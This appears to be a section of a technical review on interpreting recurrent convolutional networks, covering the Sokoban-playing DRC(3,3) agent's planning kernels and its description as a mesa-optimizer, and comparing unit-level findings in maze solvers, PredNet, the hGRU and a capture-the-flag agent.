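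*Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports that the benefit of extra thinking steps, a behavioural sign of planning, appears early and rapidly in training, then slowly fades on easier levels only. Copies of the network saved during training could show whether the extension and inhibition kernels form at the same time. Removing the inhibition from those copies and measuring the benefit again would test whether the benefit depends on inhibition.

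The detailed account of the weights comes from one DRC(3,3) network. Taufeeque and colleagues are fairly confident it also applies to others trained on Sokoban, because networks trained by separate groups perform similarly and also benefit from extra thinking steps. They acknowledge they can't prove this. Two networks could behave alike while computing their routes differently.

### Averages and individual kernels

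The clean patterns are averages over many pairs of channels. Taufeeque and colleagues also show the individual offset-corrected kernels between "down" channels. They write in the captions that many of these kernels have the ideal pattern but most do not.

The average of a group of kernels can match the predicted pattern even when few of the individual kernels do. If three of nine kernels have a weight of 1.2 in the right place and the other six have unrelated weights that cancel out, the average still has a weight of 0.4 there and almost nothing elsewhere. The average therefore shows that the group as a whole pushes activity in the predicted direction, but not that each channel in it has the right label.

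The offsets account for some of the irregularity. L0H20 has an offset of one square up, while L1H17 has none. By the rule for kernel positions, the forward weight from L0H20 to L1H17 should be two squares above the centre, which is outside a 3×3 kernel, so the pair can extend a route backward but not forward. If the computed offsets are correct, the same problem affects four of the nine pairs between the "down" channels of layers 0 and 1, and these kernels couldn't have the full pattern even if every label were right.

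Other irregular weights may belong to functions that nobody has described, or may have little effect. To find out, one could replace every kernel between path channels with its idealised version and let the network play. If it still solved most levels, the irregularities would matter little, whereas failure would mean that the averages leave out something important.

Researchers could also control for the averaging itself by shuffling the direction labels among the path channels and averaging the kernels again. If the shuffled groups still showed a clean extension pattern, that would mean the kernels tend to spread activity to neighbouring squares whatever the channels represent.

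### What the weights don't yet explain

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as partial reverse-engineering. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which shortens its walk. Their account doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch boxes. Since the path channels handle each box's route separately, the order in which the agent pushes the boxes must depend on something else.

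Some of the network's routes also remain unexplained. Moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle can change which plan the network selects, even when this does not affect the best solution. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. The unlabelled channels may contain the rules of thumb behind this behaviour, and the network seems to use them more on difficult levels.

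The researchers also tried to write the algorithm as an explicit causal graph, which would have required them to specify every step, but this didn't work well. Network pruning and automated circuit discovery, two methods for isolating the parts of a network that matter for a task, were no more successful.

### The claims about a transition model and a mesa-optimizer

A transition model predicts how actions change a situation. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the kernels represent "part of a learned transition model" because they encode how each push changes a box's position. The evidence supports the word "part", since a complete model would also predict how moving one box affects the routes of the others, and the researchers found no unified representation of the board that could do this.

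The claim that path-channel activity is a value function, an estimate of future reward, is weaker. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, calls it only "sort of a value function". The activity resembles one in that it spreads along a route and determines which route survives. But every move is penalized, so a value function should depend on a route's length, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that this activity doesn't measure length at all. Shorter routes usually win because they connect sooner. When the longer of two partly written routes won, the researchers attributed the result to the straight-extension kernels, which brought that route to the target with stronger activity.

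They also present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a learned system that itself optimises for a goal. Such systems concern safety researchers because the learned goal may differ from the one used in training. In 2024, FAR.AI's researchers had already applied the term to the network in *Pacing outside the box*, when their evidence was mostly behavioural.

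The weights make the claim more credible because they contain a mechanism that generates several routes, drops those that hit obstacles and selects one of the rest. Whether this counts as optimisation depends on how strict the definition is. The network compares routes for each box by how early and how strongly they connect, but nobody has shown that it compares complete solutions to a level.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, from an earlier FAR.AI project, offers a more modest way to describe such a system. It calls a network that can connect any two points in a maze "technically a learned optimizer", but one whose range of goals is too limited to be very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. DRC(3,3) handles a harder problem, but its known goals are similarly narrow. The folded encoder kernels start backward routes at red squares, and the extension kernels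 connect those routes to boxes.

To test whether this goal is separate from the rest of the mechanism, a researcher could write the start of a backward route at an ordinary floor square, suppress the routes from the real targets, and see whether the agent pushes a box to the new square. If it does, the planning mechanism can serve a goal other than the one it learned in training.

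## Unit-level findings in other convolutional recurrent networks

The labels for DRC(3,3) come from one kind of agent playing one game, so they do not show how well interpreting single channels works elsewhere. Researchers have also studied the internals of recurrent networks that solve mazes, predict video, trace contours and play a first-person video game. They measured different things in each, and in some cases they did not measure single units.

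Many agents use a convolutional encoder to turn the image into a flat vector and keep their memory in an ordinary LSTM. The recurrent units of these agents have no spatial position, unlike those of a ConvLSTM.

### A maze solver that fills dead ends

FAR.AI's work on Sokoban grew out of an experiment that Adrià Garriga-Alonso ran in February 2023. He trained a recurrent convolutional network, using a design that Bansal and colleagues published in 2022, to find the path between two squares of a maze. The network has no gates. It applies the same block of convolutions, T, again and again to a stack of grids, u, and the picture of the maze, d:

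u_new = T(u_previous, d)

An output stage then turns u into two scores for each pixel, one for white (on the path) and one for black. During training, the network runs for a random number of iterations before its output is evaluated, so the output has to be usable early.

Garriga-Alonso trained the network on 9×9 mazes and ran it on a 33×33 maze. He plotted the white score minus the black score after each of 40 iterations, and inferred this procedure from the pictures:

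1. The start and the goal become positive. Dead ends, which are open squares with walls on three sides, become negative.
2. At each iteration, these values spread further along the corridors.
3. At a junction, the spread waits until values have arrived from all but one of the branches.
4. If all the arriving values are negative, the junction becomes negative. If one is positive, it becomes positive. The value then spreads into the last branch.

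The mazes contain no loops, so exactly one path joins any two squares and the process can't get stuck at a junction. Suppose a corridor from the start, a corridor to the goal and a dead-end corridor meet at a junction. The dead-end corridor turns negative and the start's corridor turns positive. The junction then takes the positive value and passes it on towards the goal. This known maze-solving method is called dead-end filling.

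Garriga-Alonso based his account on a heat map of the output for a single maze. He did not label or edit the channels of u. His account describes what the network seems to compute, but does not identify which channels compute it.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested the same idea on a separately trained network of this design with 0.78 million parameters. They implemented dead-end filling as an ordinary program and compared its output with the network's on 143,000 mazes, many of which contained loops. The outputs were identical on 98.8% of the mazes.

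The mazes with loops are much stronger evidence that the network uses dead-end filling. On a maze without loops, every correct method gives the same answer, so a matching output there is only weak evidence of which method the network uses. Dead-end filling fails on loops, leaving them white because no square in a loop is a dead end, and the network left the same loops in its output.

However, the network no longer matched dead-end filling when Knutson and colleagues changed the start. Every training maze had started at a dead end, so the start had only one neighbour. When the start could have several neighbours, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved them all. Accuracy was lower when the start had more neighbours.

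Garriga-Alonso's description suggests a possible cause. If only one corridor leaves the start, the path must use it, so the network can safely spread the positive value immediately. With three corridors, the same shortcut would also mark wrong turnings. This explanation fits the errors only partly, because it predicts extra white squares, whereas some wrong outputs lacked large parts of the correct path. Knutson and colleagues also found no clear pattern in the failures. The obvious next step would be to look at the hidden channels around the start.

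They did study the hidden state as a whole, and found that it usually doesn't settle. After 3,000 iterations, it alternated between two states on 79 of 100 mazes of size 9×9 and on all 100 of size 39×39. In a few cases it jumped between two closed loops of states. The network still solved every maze in this test, because many different hidden states give the same output. Since the hidden state alternates, some channels must have different heat maps on odd and even iterations. As with L2H27 in DRC(3,3), a label for such a channel would have to specify the iteration.

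The training data also affected how easy the network was to describe. When Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on mazes with a few loops, overall accuracy rose sharply. But these networks did worse on larger mazes, and their outputs no longer matched any algorithm the researchers could identify.

### PredNet and its prediction errors

PredNet predicts the next frame of a video. Its memory consists of ConvLSTM layers, so it is built more like DRC(3,3) than the maze network is. Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2018), in *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties*, studied its units like neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, showing the network simple pictures and recording how individual units and whole layers responded.

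PredNet has four layers, numbered from 0, and each contains several kinds of unit. The R units are the ConvLSTM memory. The network uses them to predict the layer's input, A, and the E units contain the errors in that prediction:

E = [relu(A − prediction), relu(prediction − A)]

One set of E units shows where the input was higher than predicted and the other where it was lower. The next layer takes these errors as input. Lotter and colleagues also replaced the tanh in the ConvLSTM's output with a ReLU so that activations, like neurons' firing rates, could not be negative. This made the predictions about 8% worse, but it avoids the confusion over signs that makes the channels of DRC(3,3) harder to interpret.

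Most of the recordings come from E units, which compute prediction errors and aren't part of the memory. This limits the comparison with the hidden-state channels in Sokoban, because an E unit's meaning follows partly from its formula, which should make it respond to surprises.

Lotter and colleagues trained PredNet on five pairs of images, each always shown in the same order, until it could predict the second image in each pair from the first. They then followed the first image with an unexpected one. The table shows, in percent, how much larger the average response was to unexpected images than to expected ones.

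| Units | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (error) | 308 | 90 | 109 | 108 |
| A (input) | – | 78 | 109 | 108 |
| R (memory) | – | 18 | 19 | 30 |

The effect is much weaker in the memory than in the error units. The A units probably resemble the E units because they receive the errors from the layer below.

### Tuning curves and time courses

A tuning curve shows how a unit's response changes as one property of the stimulus changes and everything else stays the same. To measure tuning to length, Lotter and colleagues first found the orientation that each channel responded to most. They then showed bars of different lengths at that orientation and added up the response over ten frames. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond less to a bar once it extends beyond a certain length. The size of this effect, called length suppression, is

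100 · (R_max − R_longest) / R_max

where R_max is the response to the best length and R_longest is the response to the longest bar. If the response peaks at 10 and falls to 6, the suppression is 40%.

They then set the weights from the layer-2 memory to the layer-1 memory to zero. The median decrease in suppression was 16% for E units in layer 1, 33% for A units, and 2% for R units, though the decrease for R units was not statistically significant. Feedback from the layer above therefore causes part of the suppression. The experiment imitates one on monkeys, in which cooling a higher visual area weakened length suppression in a lower one. It tests what causes a unit's tuning, whereas the Sokoban edits tested how a channel affects later behaviour.

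A label score would not capture this kind of tuning. For example, one unit might give responses of 5, 10 and 6 to short, medium and long bars, and another might give 10 to all three. If both give 0 when no bar is present, both have a perfect AUC for the label "bar", and only their tuning curves distinguish them.

Tuning curves would also be easy to measure in DRC(3,3). One could put a box and a target in an open row, vary the distance between them from one square to six, and plot the activation of L1H13 halfway along the route. If activity fades as a route grows, the curve should fall. In recorded games, by contrast, distance varies together with the wall layout and the number of boxes left. However, designed stimuli can be unlike anything in training. PredNet, for example, learned from videos filmed by a car-mounted camera, which look very different from a single bar on a grey background.

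When an object appeared on a grey background and later disappeared, the average activity of the E units in all four layers peaked after each change, but many individual units peaked at other times. In layer 1, the average for R units also rose between the third and fifth frames after the object appeared. Only a few very active units caused this rise, so the average did not represent the layer as a whole.

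Time courses can also help show where a response comes from. An illusory contour is an edge that people see although nothing is drawn there, as when four notched circles seem to form the corners of a square. Lotter and colleagues compared the response to this figure, R_i, with the response to a similar control figure, R_c:

index = (R_i − R_c) / (R_i + R_c)

The layer averages were positive for both control figures and every unit type tested, but only half of the 12 values were statistically significant. The largest was 0.15, meaning the response to the illusion was about 35% stronger than to the control. In the E units, layer 2 peaked one frame before layer 1. This order suggests that layer 1 gets the contour through feedback from layer 2, whose receptive fields are large enough to cover the whole figure.

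An experiment with PredNet shows why unit-level results need a control with random weights. PredNet's E units responded more strongly to exaggerated faces than to average ones, but so did the E units of an untrained copy, probably because exaggerated faces have more contrast and sharper edges. Training on rotating faces made the effect much larger, and only this increase can be attributed to learning.

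The recurrent state can also change how a network responds to later input. *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli* examines how prolonged exposure to one stimulus affects the precision with which PredNet's R layers encode others. PredNet's units have no built-in adaptation mechanism, so any change must come from what the network carries over from earlier frames.

### Border-ownership units

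In *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos*, Ye, Wessel and Franken (2025) tested PredNet for border ownership signals. The border between an object and its background belongs to the object. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond differently to the same border depending on which side the object is on, even when the part of the image they respond to directly is identical.

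Ye and colleagues first mapped each unit's receptive field, the part of the image that drives it, by showing the network scattered spots. This also shows any displacement of the field without assuming a label for the unit. The equivalent in DRC(3,3) would be to change one square of the board at a time and record which units respond.

They then selected units whose receptive field contained one edge of a square but none of its other edges. They placed the square first on one side of that edge and then on the other, and swapped the colours so that contrast could not explain the difference. The border-ownership index is

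(R_1 − R_2) / (R_1 + R_2)

where R_1 and R_2 are the responses with the square on each side, taken over both colourings. A unit counted as selective if its average index over all orientations was larger than expected from shuffled labels, with p below 0.05.

Between 20% and 40% of the candidate E units in layers 1 to 3 passed, compared with 8.7% in layer 0. About 5% would pass by chance, so where 20% passed, up to a quarter of the selective units could be false positives. These are counts of units, so if the same channel qualified at several neighbouring positions, the 133 selective units in layer 2 would represent fewer than 133 channels.

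The same test on a PredNet trained on still images found no more selective units than chance would produce, so neither the architecture alone nor training on pictures without movement explains them. The signal also persisted after Ye and colleagues replaced the square with an edge that could belong to either side. The units then responded differently to identical images depending on the earlier frames, so a label that referred only to the current image would be wrong here.

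Finally, they set groups of units to zero. On videos of moving squares, removing border-ownership units generally increased the prediction error more than removing the same number of other candidate units. The difference remained when they matched the two groups by how strongly the units responded to the videos. The cache ablation on DRC(3,3) lacked such a control.

On 41 ordinary road videos, border-ownership units in layer 2 still mattered more than the others, but the data were too noisy to repeat the matched comparison. The ablation shows that these units help with prediction, but not whether they help because they represent border ownership or because of something else they respond to. A more direct test would switch a unit's signal from one side to the other and check whether the predicted object moves with it.

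### Contour networks and their kernels

*Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduces the hGRU, a network designed to decide whether one of several dashed curves connects two small circles. The hGRU is a single recurrent layer with 25 channels and 15×15 kernels. Its state consists of maps, as in a ConvLSTM, but its gates and updates are different.

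Each step has an inhibitory stage and an excitatory stage. Let X be the encoded image, H the state from the previous step and W the kernels that connect units across the image. The inhibitory stage computes

C₁ = W ∗ (gain · H)

H₁ = tanh(X − C₁ · (αH + μ))

where the gain is a gate and α and μ are learned numbers for each channel. The μ term subtracts a fixed multiple of C₁, while the α term subtracts more where H is already high. The excitatory stage applies the same kernels to H₁, combines the result with H₁, and uses a second gate to mix this into the old state.

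The hGRU needed four steps for curves of 6 dashes, six for 9 dashes and eight for 14 dashes. On the longest curves, the closest feedforward competitors needed at least 200 times as many parameters to match it. Linsley and colleagues suggest that activity spreads from one end of the curve to the other while the network suppresses the distracting curves.

Linsley and colleagues based their interpretation on the kernels and did not label single units. The kernels appeared to show excitation between segments along the same line and inhibition between segments at right angles. This resembles the Sokoban kernels, which extend straight routes and suppress competing directions. Both tasks involve connecting distant points through local steps, so similar kernels make sense. Linsley and colleagues judged the kernels' similarity to connections in the visual cortex by eye and gave no score for it.

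They also tested versions of the hGRU without the linear or the quadratic interactions, and these did worse. They trained each version separately, so the result shows that the full set of interactions helps a network learn the task. It doesn't show what any channel does in the finished network.

With only 25 channels, the hGRU would be even easier to inspect than DRC(3,3). If the proposed mechanism is right, some channels should become active along the curve from the marked ends inwards, advancing by one stretch at each step. A program could test this, because the code that generates the images determines which pixels belong to which curve.

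### Selective units without a location

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena, where two teams try to take each other's flags. A convolutional network encodes the agent's view, and two ordinary LSTMs, one updating faster than the other, process the result. The agent also has an external memory store, but its memory is not a map.

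Jaderberg and colleagues defined 200 yes-or-no features by asking 40 questions about the game at five points in time. Linear probes on the LSTM states could predict many of them. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases had an AUC of 91%, compared with 70% for a simpler agent trained by self-play. They also probed an untrained agent as a control.

To find selective single units, the researchers recorded 100 games of 4,500 steps each. For each feature, a program chose the single unit and threshold that best distinguished steps with the feature from steps without it. If this rule was right on more than 97% of the steps, they called the unit distinctly selective. The main agent had four such units and the simpler agent had two. One unit was active exactly when a teammate held the flag.

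Accuracy can be misleading for rare features. If a feature is true on 2% of steps, always answering "no" is 98% accurate. Jaderberg and colleagues also plotted the units' activations in different game situations, which helps guard against this, but precision and recall would have been more informative.

How these units developed during training is relevant to whether to interpret channels or directions. Information about the flag was spread over many units after about 45,000 games, but a single unit represented it by about 200,000 games. An ordinary LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, as a ConvLSTM's gates act on each channel, so the argument that gates favour separate features doesn't depend on the memory being a map.

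Because there was no map to show which parts of the image were relevant, the researchers calculated how much a small change in each pixel would change a unit's activation. For a unit that represented whether an opponent held a flag, the most important pixels were at first those showing the flag carrier. After the agent or a teammate stopped the carrier and the flag was returned, the important pixels were those of the on-screen display. That display shows the flag's status, so the unit may partly repeat information already in the image.

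Jaderberg and colleagues report no ablation or editing of single units. Their evidence shows what the four units track and which pixels affect them, but not whether the agent uses them to play.

### What makes a unit readable

The studies differ too much for a ranking of the networks.

| Network | Recurrent part | What researchers read | Main result | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | ConvLSTM | All 96 hidden channels | 75 labelled | Channel edits, group ablation |
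| Maze network | Convolutions without gates | Output and whole hidden state | 98.8% match with dead-end filling | None on channels |
| PredNet | ConvLSTM | Mostly error units | 20–40% of candidates in layers 1–3 signal border ownership | Unit ablation, feedback removed |
| hGRU | Gated convolutions | Kernels | Excitation along lines | Interactions removed before training |
| Capture-the-flag agent | Two ordinary LSTMs | Single units | Four distinctly selective units | None on units |

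These studies don't give comparable shares of interpretable units because they chose units differently. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to label every channel. Ye and colleagues tested preselected units for one property, so the rest may have clear meanings that the study didn't look for. Jaderberg and colleagues searched for the best unit for each feature, so the share of interpretable units is unknown.

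Small networks are easier to inspect, but it is less clear that their channels are more meaningful. The maze network is smaller than DRC(3,3) and the hGRU has fewer channels, but neither study labelled channels one by one. The large capture-the-flag agent has at least a few units with clear meanings.

Grid-like tasks mainly make labels easier to check. The flag units show that selective units can exist without a grid, at least for facts about the whole game that have no location. There is no comparable evidence that an LSTM placed after an encoder stores something like a planned route in single units, each of which would have to represent both a place and a direction.

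Labels are also easier to find when they match something the network receives or produces. The maze network's readable map is its output, PredNet's error units follow a formula, and flag status is visible on the screen. The next-action channels of DRC(3,3) are another example. Border ownership and the long-term path channels are better evidence that a network can develop readable units on its own, because their labels are neither visible at that point in the image nor part of what the network was trained to output.

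Comparing Sokoban agents could separate the effect of the task from that of the memory's shape. Guez and colleagues trained agents on the same levels with flat LSTMs instead of ConvLSTMs. One could find the single unit in each kind of agent that best matches each label, such as "a box will move right from this square", and score those units on new levels. If the flat LSTM also had clear units for particular squares and directions, the grid-shaped memory would matter mostly for convenience. If only probes could recover the routes from the flat LSTM, the grid shape would probably be one reason single channels are readable in the ConvLSTM. The flat agents solve fewer levels, so the comparison should use levels that both kinds can solve.

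Weather forecasting, the original use of the ConvLSTM, would test how much the task matters, because it has grid-shaped data and a measured answer at every point but no boxes, targets or discrete moves. A channel for "rain will move east from here" would be a close counterpart to a path channel, and its label could be checked against later radar images.
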